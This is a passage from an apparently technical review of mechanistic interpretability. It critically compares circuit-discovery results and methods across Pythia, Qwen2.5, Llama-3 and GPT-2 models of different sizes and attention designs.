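For the final model, Yao and colleagues pruned the circuit partly by hand to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating it removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb, and swapping its activations produced 83% of the full effect. The difference between these 18 neurons in Pythia-1B and the 200 in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't measure how circuits grow with model size, because the two circuits were held to different standards. Yao and colleagues excluded the first FFN block and several token positions and accepted a less complete account of the behaviour, while the 200-neuron circuit had to stand in for all the FFN neurons in the network.

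## The same tasks traced across the Pythia models

Comparing circuits across model sizes requires the same procedure and standard for every model. The best-known attempt is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). It traces four tasks through Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and concludes that circuits found in small models can be informative about larger ones. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and whole FFN blocks, so their sizes don't show how many neurons a task needs. An FFN block counts as one component whether it has 2,048 neurons, as in Pythia-70M, or 8,192, as in Pythia-1.4B.

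### Four tasks that small models can learn

Pythia suits the question because its models share a basic design, training setup and training text. EleutherAI, the research group that built the models, also released 154 checkpoints of each one, which are copies saved at different points in training. Researchers can use these to see how much a circuit changes within a single model and compare that with the differences between sizes.

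Each example comes with a corrupted version that changes the right answer or pushes the model towards a wrong one.

| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Change in the corrupted version | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | name of the other gender | 70 |
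| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | start year 1701 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "The key" | 200 |

These tasks are easy by design. Every model except Pythia-70M performed about equally well by the end of training, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. On the indirect-object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

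### Ranking the connections

An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Tigges and colleagues disable an edge by giving the receiving component the sender's activation from the corrupted sentence. They leave the sender's other edges intact. This is harsher than mean ablation because the substituted value favours the wrong answer rather than being neutral.

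Testing every edge this way would take too long for so many checkpoints. They therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effects of all edges in a fixed number of passes through the model. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · gᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and the corrupted sentence, and gᵥ is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input, averaged over several steps between the two sentences. An edge scores zero if its sender's output is the same on both.

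They then ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The search ranged from a single edge to 5% of all edges. They left the two largest Pythia models out of this step because of the compute it would have required.

### A three-step algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

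The indirect-object task has the best-understood circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) first described it in GPT-2 small, and Tigges and colleagues found a similar algorithm in Pythia:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token, while an induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier copy.
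2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on which name was repeated and where, which steers later heads away from it.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

To test whether other models use the same algorithm, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour and calculated how much of each step these heads explain. A step's score is the classified heads' share of the total effect of all heads feeding that step, so 1.5 logits out of 2 gives 75%. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the last step scored above 70% and the other two generally scored above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed roughly level through the rest of training.

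There were exceptions. Pythia-70M never learned the task, and the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression heads help in Pythia, but in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name.

The test for the first step is lenient, since a head qualifies if it scores above average as either an induction head or a duplicate-token head. However, the researchers also checked attention patterns by hand. More seriously, they compared the full algorithm on only one of the four tasks. For the greater-than task, they tracked types of attention head instead. The pronoun and agreement tasks depend mostly on FFN blocks, which have no comparable list of roles.

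The individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", stopped doing this late in training, while another head began doing it. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

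Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads emerged at different speeds and with different strengths across the Pythia model sizes.

### Whether the circuits grow

Tigges and colleagues report that larger models need more components for the same task. They averaged the number of components in each model's circuits over all checkpoints and correlated this average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

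Pythia has only six sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant. The p-values are about 0.01 for that task, 0.11 for the two tasks with correlations of 0.72, and 0.21 for pronouns. All four correlations are positive, but they come from the same six models, so they are not independent evidence.

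Averaging over all checkpoints is also a problem, because the average includes checkpoints from before a model had learned the task. Tigges and colleagues describe circuits from such checkpoints as generally not meaningful. On the indirect-object task, Pythia-70M has the smallest circuits, but it can't do the task. Its performance is close to zero, so keeping 80% of it may take very few components.

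Even a reliable increase in the number of components per circuit wouldn't mean that circuits take up a larger share of the model. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and FFN blocks, Pythia-1.4B has 408 and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. Across the six sizes, the total number of components correlates with parameter count at about 0.90. If every circuit took up the same share of its model's components, circuit size would also correlate with parameter count at about 0.90. The reported values are therefore compatible with a constant share, but a correlation alone can't show whether the share rises, falls or stays the same. Calculating the share would require the number of components in each circuit, which appears only in plotted curves.

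Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads taking on the same roles rather than each head becoming more specialised. This could be true, but part of the growth could also come from the search. If 5% of edges was a hard upper limit, it allowed far fewer edges in Pythia-70M than in the larger models, which have many more edges in total.

### Different circuits for the same computation

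*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two circuits that look different also compute different things. It uses a copying task made of unrelated words. The model receives five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated ones.

They varied only how common the words were. Four frequency bands each covered about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies in the training text, with word lengths matched across bands, and a fifth condition mixed all four. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition from freshly drawn words, for 75 in all. Their extraction method, ACDC, disables edges to test them and removes an edge if disabling it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

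The overlap in the table below is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. It compares circuits extracted from different draws of the same frequency band. The counts of components and retained edges are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Heads and FFN blocks | All edges | Share of edges kept | Edges kept | Overlap within a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
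| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.385 |

An overlap of 0.385 means that about 56% of the edges in one circuit reappear in another of equal size. Chance would give an overlap of only about 0.014, but simply repeating the extraction in Pythia-1.4B still replaces almost half of the circuit. Using a different frequency band lowered the overlap only slightly, to 0.366.

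These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to the core of edges that appeared in all five. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting accuracy gain on the other conditions was 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from. Even in Pythia-70M, it was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges helped very little, so the added edges were useful, but not specifically for rare or common words.

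The accuracy recovered by the shared part of the circuits also depends on how "shared" is defined. Edges shared by most of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges common to all five recovered 71.4% in the smallest model but only 13.7% in the largest. This drop does not by itself show that larger models have less of a common mechanism, because a larger network has more interchangeable routes, and requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions discards many useful ones.

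The transfer test can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. They found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the five Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task. Each of these comparisons was within a single model, so they don't show that a circuit can be transferred from one size to another.

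### What the falling share of edges can show

The share of edges kept follows the number of edges in the network more closely than the number of parameters. It falls from 30.9% to 2.8% between the smallest and largest models, which looks like increasing sparsity. However, the share is about twice as high in Pythia-1B as in Pythia-410M, which has fewer parameters but more layers and heads. Pythia-1B also has fewer kept edges than Pythia-160M.

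Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are a better pair to compare because they have the same number of components and edges. The larger model's circuit had about 1,300 fewer edges, a reduction of roughly a third. But Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the pruning threshold separately for each model, and the one for Pythia-1.4B was one step looser. One step changes circuit size by a factor of about two to three, which could explain the whole reduction. Even at the same threshold, the two circuits could differ in how well they reproduce the model, so a fair comparison would need circuits that perform equally well.

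The extraction method could also affect the growth reported in 2024. At circuit sizes matched to ACDC's, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the original accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Tigges and colleagues let each circuit grow until it reached 80% of performance, so a poor ranking of edges would make their circuits larger rather than less faithful. If EAP-IG ranks edges worse in larger models, circuits would appear to grow even if the number of edges needed stayed the same. The size of this effect on their tasks is unknown. Copying requires the target to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while their indirect-object score compares only two names.

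### How the unit of comparison changes the answer

Suppose an attention head sends its output to 100 later components and a circuit contains two of those connections. An edge-level test keeps only those two, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level testing raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They class the 2024 study as head-level. That is true of its comparisons of circuit size and membership, which count components, but its 80% test disabled individual edges.

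Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem when comparing different models. They trained versions of one eight-layer transformer, with about 416 million parameters, to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the proof language Lean. Some tasks required one proof rule and others a combination. They mainly compared ordinary models with models in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero.

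The circuits had little in common when compared by groups of connections, and the overlap was sometimes close to a random baseline. The same circuits overlapped a lot when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. Choosing among tied heads at random sharply reduced the overlap, so the tie-breaking rule accounted for much of the apparent agreement.

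Circuit size was a more stable basis for comparison. Sheng and Fu used reinforcement learning to train models further from three different starting points. When they repeated the extraction of their most compact type of circuit, the three groups of models kept the same order by relative circuit size. This gives some support to comparing sizes even when the lists of components disagree. But their main experiments used only one model size, so they couldn't test whether an ordering by parameter count would be equally stable.

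Some structural differences between circuits reflect differences in function. In the models with sparse weights, ablating the components found only in circuits for combined rules lowered accuracy on those tasks and had little effect on the single-rule tasks. As in the positive control with two rules, an intervention could show whether circuits with different components also functioned differently.

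### Which description carries over

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks when two models can be said to have the same circuit. Comparing lists of components doesn't settle this for models of different sizes, because the sixth head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M has no designated counterpart in Pythia-2.8B. Even within one model, such lists change during training and between repeated extractions.

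The roles and their order carry over better. The indirect-object algorithm recurs with small differences in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the copying task, heads that attend to the previous token feed induction heads, and 85–100% of this core mechanism appeared in all five conditions. A description of roles is easier to match than a list of edges, though, and it may hide differences. Franco and colleagues (2026), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss, found that the same name-mover head can receive different internal signals depending on how the sentence is arranged.

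The evidence for a persistent algorithm is therefore strongest for short copying or token-retrieval tasks that small models already do well. For agreement and pronouns, the evidence is more about performance and circuit structure than about a shared sequence of steps. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that trends will differ for more complex tasks, which small models can't solve and which can be solved in more ways.

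The shared training data may also explain some of the consistency. Name-mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models that learned the indirect-object task, and those models were trained on the same text in the same order. Models trained on other text, or with a different attention design, could learn a different algorithm even at the same size.

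## Attention design compared with parameter count

The number of attention heads a task relies on may depend more on a model's attention design than on its size. Venkatesh (2026) argues this in *Architecture, Not Scale*, based on three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Breaking a task took more ablations in Pythia than in Qwen2.5, often many more. If attention design is the cause, some large models could be easier to analyse than small ones.

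### Separate and shared keys and values

At each token position, an attention head works with three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head i has its own queries Q, keys K and values V:

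outputᵢ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, r query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head:

outputᵢ = softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so the ratio r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 share the second. Sharing saves memory because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Query heads in the same group can still attend to different positions because each has its own queries.

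### Counting ablations until a task breaks

Venkatesh used three tasks. The first is the indirect-object task from the Pythia circuit studies, with 500 sentences. The second tests induction with 200 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, a pair A B appears once and A then appears again, so the model should predict B. The third tests recall of facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France, from a list of 493. Venkatesh tested each model both on the facts it could answer and on the facts that all three models in its family could answer (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5).

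The measure is how many heads one has to ablate, in order of importance, to lower the task score by 80%. A low number means a concentrated circuit.

| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Indirect object | Induction | Shared facts | Own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
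| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction task, so it had no working circuit to break. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, Venkatesh gives one ablation in the results table and eight in part of the text. Eight better fits the description of this model as having a partial backup pathway. The discrepancy affects Venkatesh's claim that fact circuits in Qwen2.5 collapse to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number of ablations is the same at both sizes, and only the location of the most important head changes.

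Model size also affects these results. The induction count rises from 22 to 28 between the two larger Pythia models, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that the circuit spreads out. But the count falls from 5.7% to 2.7% as a share of all heads. On each Pythia model's own facts, the count drops from 135 to 4 with no change in attention design, although the larger models also recalled more facts, and harder ones.

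### One ablation can disable seven heads

The counts for the two families use different units. Disabling a head in Pythia removes one head's output, but disabling a key-value head in Qwen2.5 removes the values that six or seven query heads depend on. The rankings suggest that Venkatesh's ablations disabled key-value heads in Qwen2.5. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five most important heads for the indirect-object task all belong to the same key-value group, so they are probably one ablation listed five times.

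Converting the induction counts to query heads removes most of the difference. The figures below assume that each ablation in Qwen2.5 affected a different group, so they are upper limits.

| Model | Ablations for induction | Query heads disabled | Share of all query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | up to 14 | up to 4.2% |
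| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | up to 36 | up to 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | up to 42 | up to 5.4% |

Converting to query heads reverses the result on the indirect-object task, with 6 or 7 heads in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 5 in Pythia. A large gap remains only for the facts, with 6 or 7 query heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models and 50 to 135 in Pythia on shared facts.

Query heads in Qwen2.5 share key-value heads, but their outputs can be ablated separately because each query head produces its own weighted sum before the attention block combines them. This counts against treating the key-value head as the natural unit. If disabling one query head did as much damage as disabling its whole group, that would be evidence of concentration in that head.

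### Damage to the task or to the whole model

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the bottleneck for facts and the most important head for the indirect-object task are both in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on this layer's output, so ablating it may damage the model's handling of text in general. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) supports this concern with experiments showing that information from previous tokens matters far more in a model's bottom layers than in its top ones.

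As a control for the indirect-object task, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that some heads aren't essential, but not that the layer-0 head is specific to the task. Ablating the other key-value heads in layer 0 would be a better control. For facts, Venkatesh attributes the same 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to ablating one key-value head and to ablating all the heads in layer 0, so it is unclear whether the second key-value head matters.

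Checking the model's loss on ordinary text would also help, because task accuracy alone may not show that an ablation has damaged the whole model. Xu (2026) did this check in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, using a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and on retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four layer-0 heads lowered retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 13%, but raised the loss to 3.96.

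Venkatesh also disabled heads by setting values to zero. Unlike mean ablation, this removes a head's constant contribution too, which may add to the damage.

### Different facts and different prompts

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention design. The tests on facts also differed. Pythia had to complete sentences, while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had a different set of shared facts.

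The choice of facts also weakens the claim that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable. In Qwen2.5, the same heads mattered for the shared facts and for each model's own facts, whereas in the larger Pythia models the heads changed. But the two tests used mostly the same facts in Qwen2.5, where the shared facts make up 70–86% of each model's own set, compared with only 24% in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where they make up 92%, the number of heads that mattered didn't change either.

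Two results for Pythia-6.9B are also hard to reconcile. Ablating layer 16 reportedly causes 100% damage on the model's own 357 facts, but ablating any single layer causes no more than 30% on the 84 shared facts. The shared facts are among the 357, so these percentages can't both be losses of accuracy on the same prompts.

### Three induction heads in Pythia-1B

Xu found much smaller induction circuits in Pythia, whose attention heads don't share keys or values. Xu first selects heads with an induction head's attention pattern. These heads give the token after an earlier copy of the current token at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, or about 20% in a 256-token sequence. Xu then ablates all the selected heads together and compares the effect with that of ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers.

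The circuit contained 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M and 3 of the 128 in Pythia-1B. Across models with 124 million to 1 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token), the circuits had between 3 and 11 heads. Ablating the three heads in Pythia-1B reduced the share of correct predictions from 4.05% to 0.25%.

The difference between 3 heads in Pythia-1B and 22 in Pythia-1.4B comes at least partly from how each researcher measured damage. Pythia-1.4B's loss on the induction task was 5.8 nats better than chance. If 80% damage means losing 80% of this advantage, the average probability of the right token has to fall about a hundredfold. Xu counts a prediction as lost when any other token scores higher than the right one. Since Pythia-1B was initially right only 4% of the time, a small disturbance could bring its accuracy close to zero.

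A third study, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), fits this explanation. It used loss to measure copying in GPT-2 small and found that ablating the model's five induction heads removed only 61% of the benefit of having seen the text before. Ablating a group of 30 heads, chosen by how closely their weights align, removed 95%. In a GPT-2-style model of the same size but with different training, disabling just six heads reduced Xu's accuracy measure by 95%.

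The two methods also count different parts of the mechanism. Besides the three induction heads in Pythia-1B, Xu found eight previous-token heads, which feed induction heads. Ablating these eight also reduced accuracy to zero, so a full list of the heads involved would have at least 11 entries.

Heads also differ in size, with 64 dimensions each in Pythia-410M, 128 in Pythia-1.4B and 256 in Pythia-1B. Xu's 11 heads in Pythia-410M have 704 dimensions in total, and the 3 in Pythia-1B have 768, so the apparent drop in circuit size disappears when size is measured in dimensions.

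Pythia-160M, the smallest, is the only Pythia model that both Venkatesh and Xu tested, and their results conflict. Venkatesh found no induction circuit in it, while Xu reduced accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05% by ablating two heads.

Xu's accuracy measure for Pythia-1B is a poor basis for an exact head count because it can rise ninefold when random heads are removed. Using a looser threshold that selects 11 heads, Xu ablated nine random control sets of the same size from the same layers. Accuracy then ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% in the intact model, and Xu found no consistent explanation. Xu's Pythia-1B result still counts against the idea that multi-head attention necessarily spreads induction over dozens of heads.

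### Post-training as another possible cause

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, in five Qwen models from three generations. It measures the ratio of the last feed-forward block's contribution to the choice between agreeing and disagreeing to the contribution already present in the residual stream when it enters that layer. This ratio describes where the signal comes from and doesn't count neurons or heads.

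| Model | Parameters | Feed-forward contribution relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0.23 |

The ratio doesn't follow model size. Liu and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to each generation's recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. The two Qwen3.5 models support this, since their ratios are almost equal even though one model is twice the size of the other. The two 4-billion-parameter models also support it, since they come from different generations and have quite different ratios. But the largest difference in the table is between the two Qwen2.5 models, which belong to the same generation. Generations may also differ in pretraining, so comparing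 each model before and after post-training would test the explanation more directly.

Post-training could affect Venkatesh's comparison in the same way. Venkatesh calls the Qwen2.5 models "instruction-aware", whereas the Pythia models are base models.

### What a controlled experiment would need

The simplest experiment uses a small and a large model with multi-head attention and a small and a large model with grouped-query attention, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and recipe. If attention design matters more than size, switching the design should change the circuit more than switching the size does.

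Each of the four models would have to be trained several times from different random starting points. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times, and the most prominent heads for the retrieval task were in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 in the others. A shift to layer 0 between a single run of Qwen2.5-0.5B and a single run of Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore be due to chance.

Training matched models with different attention designs is feasible. *Memory Attention* (2026) includes 24-layer models trained on the same data, with 16 query heads of the same width and either 16 or 8 key-value heads. In the models with 8 key-value heads, only two query heads share each one, so a stronger test would need groups as large as Qwen2.5's. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) compares the benchmark scores of several attention designs in models with up to 30 billion parameters.

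Converting an existing model takes less compute than training one from scratch. *GQA* (2023) describes how to merge a trained model's key and value heads and then continue training for 5% of the original amount. The converted model would start from the original's circuits, though, so it could show how merging changes existing circuits but not which circuits form when a model is trained with shared keys and values from the start.

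The evidence from other designs with shared keys and values is mixed. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) found that all five induction heads in a 114-million-parameter model were in a single layer. The model's heads share a compressed representation of keys and values. They note that they had only one training run and no matched multi-head model for comparison. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports induction heads in at least four layers of Gemma-2-2B, which uses grouped-query attention.

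The measurements would need changes too:

- Ablate single query heads in both designs, then groups of six or seven in both.
- Use mean ablation, and report the loss on ordinary text alongside the task score.
- Compare each layer-0 head with other heads in layer 0.
- Give every model the same facts in the same prompt format.
- Report counts and shares of heads, at several levels of damage.

Most of these changes require no new training. Ablating Qwen2.5's query heads one at a time would show how much of the published difference comes from the choice of unit to count.

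## Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If small models are a guide to large ones, a small model's circuit should help predict which components a larger model relies on. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits found separately in each Pythia model, so their study doesn't test this. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does test such predictions. Its method, DFA, beat the controls in Llama-3 but barely beat them in Qwen2.5, and it requires training on the larger model.

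### From a small model's scores to a large model's mask

DFA starts from a list s of importance scores, one for each attention head and each FFN block in the smaller (source) model. A score estimates how much the model's performance would change if the component had its activation from a corrupted prompt instead of the original, clean one. A matrix W converts the list into scores t for the components of the larger (target) model, and each of these becomes a mask value m between 0 and 1:

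t = sW

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Shao and colleagues then run the target model on the corrupted prompt and mix in activations from the clean one:

mixed activation = m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation)

Suppose the source model has two components, A with an importance of 2 and B with an importance of 1, and the target model has three, P, Q and R. Each has an activation of 10 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. (Real activations are vectors.)

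| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A | 1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Weight from B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Target score t | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Mask value m | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Mixed activation | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

P is almost fully restored to its clean state, Q is halfway there, and R stays corrupted. Training adjusts the weights in W to minimise

loss = KL(clean output, mixed output) + λ × (average mask value)

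The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the mixed run's output probabilities are from those on the clean prompt. The second term, weighted by a constant λ, penalises large masks, because restoring every component would trivially reproduce the clean output. For example, if restoring Q does not change the output, training lowers Q's mask value. For the test, Shao and colleagues rank the target components by t and keep the highest-ranked ones, varying the share they keep.

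### What the scores measure

Shao and colleagues score a ranking by the area under its faithfulness curve, a measure from the benchmark *MIB* (2025). MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and joins the points with straight lines. A ranking that recovers nothing until the whole model is intact therefore still scores 0.25, the area of the triangle between 50% and 100%. Shao and colleagues report the same score for an untrained random W on every task in Llama-3 3B, so 0.25 is effectively zero.

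The measure also gives small circuits little weight, so a good score doesn't imply a sparse circuit. A score of 0.44 could come from a ranking that recovers none of the performance with 20% of the components and just under half of it with 50%. In Llama-3 3B, which has 700 heads and FFN blocks, 50% would be 350 components.

### Llama-3 from 1 to 3 billion parameters

The main experiment uses the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 to predict circuits in the 3-billion-parameter one. These predictions are compared with direct attribution, which applies the same scoring method to the larger model itself. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of science questions.

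| Task | Direct attribution | DFA, trained on the same task | DFA, task left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

DFA matches or beats direct attribution on average, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. But its whole advantage comes from three of the six tasks, where direct attribution almost completely fails, scoring between 0.25 and 0.28. On the other three, direct attribution averages 0.49, and DFA averages 0.44 when the task being tested is left out of its training.

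Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution works better in smaller models and that a small model's cleaner scores can therefore make up for a larger model's poor ones. Their Llama-3 results show the opposite trend. Direct attribution averages 0.31 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.38 in the 3-billion one and 0.73 in the 8-billion one, although they label the 0.31 as coming from an edge-based variant.

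Leaving a task out is also a less strict test than it sounds, because a similar task often stays in the training set. Subtraction stays in when addition is tested, and one ARC set stays in when the other is tested. Only the indirect-object and multiple-choice tasks have no similar task in training, and they score 0.31 and 0.48. The amount of training data also differs. For multiple choice, W was trained on either 110 examples of the task itself or 65,170 examples of the other five tasks, which may be why it did better when multiple choice was left out.

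### Larger gaps and other families

The next table gives averages over tasks. The averages for the two controls were calculated from the published scores for each task. Qwen2.5 was tested on five tasks, which did not include addition.

| Source and target | Direct attribution | DFA, same task | DFA, task left out | Scrambled scores | Permuted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
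| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 predicts the 8-billion model's circuits about as well (0.46) as the 3-billion model's (0.44). Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between models grows. It does weaken as a share of the direct-attribution score, but only because that score nearly doubles from the 3-billion model to the 8-billion one. On left-out tasks, the 3-billion model predicts the 8-billion model's circuits less well than the 1-billion model does, even though it is closer in size.

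The scrambled control shuffles the importance scores among the source components after training. In the toy example, swapping A's and B's scores makes Q the top-ranked component instead of P. The permuted control shuffles the columns of W, so that each target component receives the score meant for another. Both controls clearly lower the average in Llama-3, so the predictions there depend on which source components are important and on how W connects them to the target. There are exceptions, such as ARC-Challenge from 3 to 8 billion parameters, where the scrambled control reaches 0.49 and DFA reaches at most 0.34.

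In Qwen2.5, DFA is barely distinguishable from its controls. With a simpler way of computing importance, scrambled scores beat DFA's best result on multiple choice for all three pairs, for example by 0.57 to 0.37 when the 0.5-billion-parameter model is used to predict the 3-billion-parameter model's circuit. This contradicts the paper's statement that DFA outperforms simple baselines in all cases.

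Prediction also fails for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. When this task is left out of training, DFA scores 0.25 for all three GPT-2 pairs, while direct attribution scores 1.42 in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large. (Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit that omits counterproductive components can outperform the full model.) A similar algorithm for this task recurs across Pythia sizes, so a shared algorithm doesn't guarantee that one can predict which components carry it out.

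### How much of the prediction comes from the small model

Training W requires running the target model on tens of thousands of clean and corrupted prompts when one task is left out. DFA therefore needs data from the large model, as well as the smaller one, to identify the large model's important components. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and argue that the method is worthwhile when one matrix serves many tasks. But outside researchers couldn't use it to predict the circuits of a model whose internals only its developer can access.

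One control predicts the larger model's circuit without training on that model. It assigns each source layer's scores to the two target layers closest in relative depth. When predicting from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one, it scored 0.25 on all six tasks, no better than random.

The scrambled control also doesn't show whether W carries information about the particular task. Suppose A has an importance of about 2 and B of about 1 on every task. Training could then find one list of target components useful for all six tasks, and W could produce that list from any normal set of source scores. Scrambling the scores would still ruin the prediction, even though the small model had contributed nothing specific to the task. Feeding W the source scores from a different task would test this, as would training one mask directly on the target without the source model.

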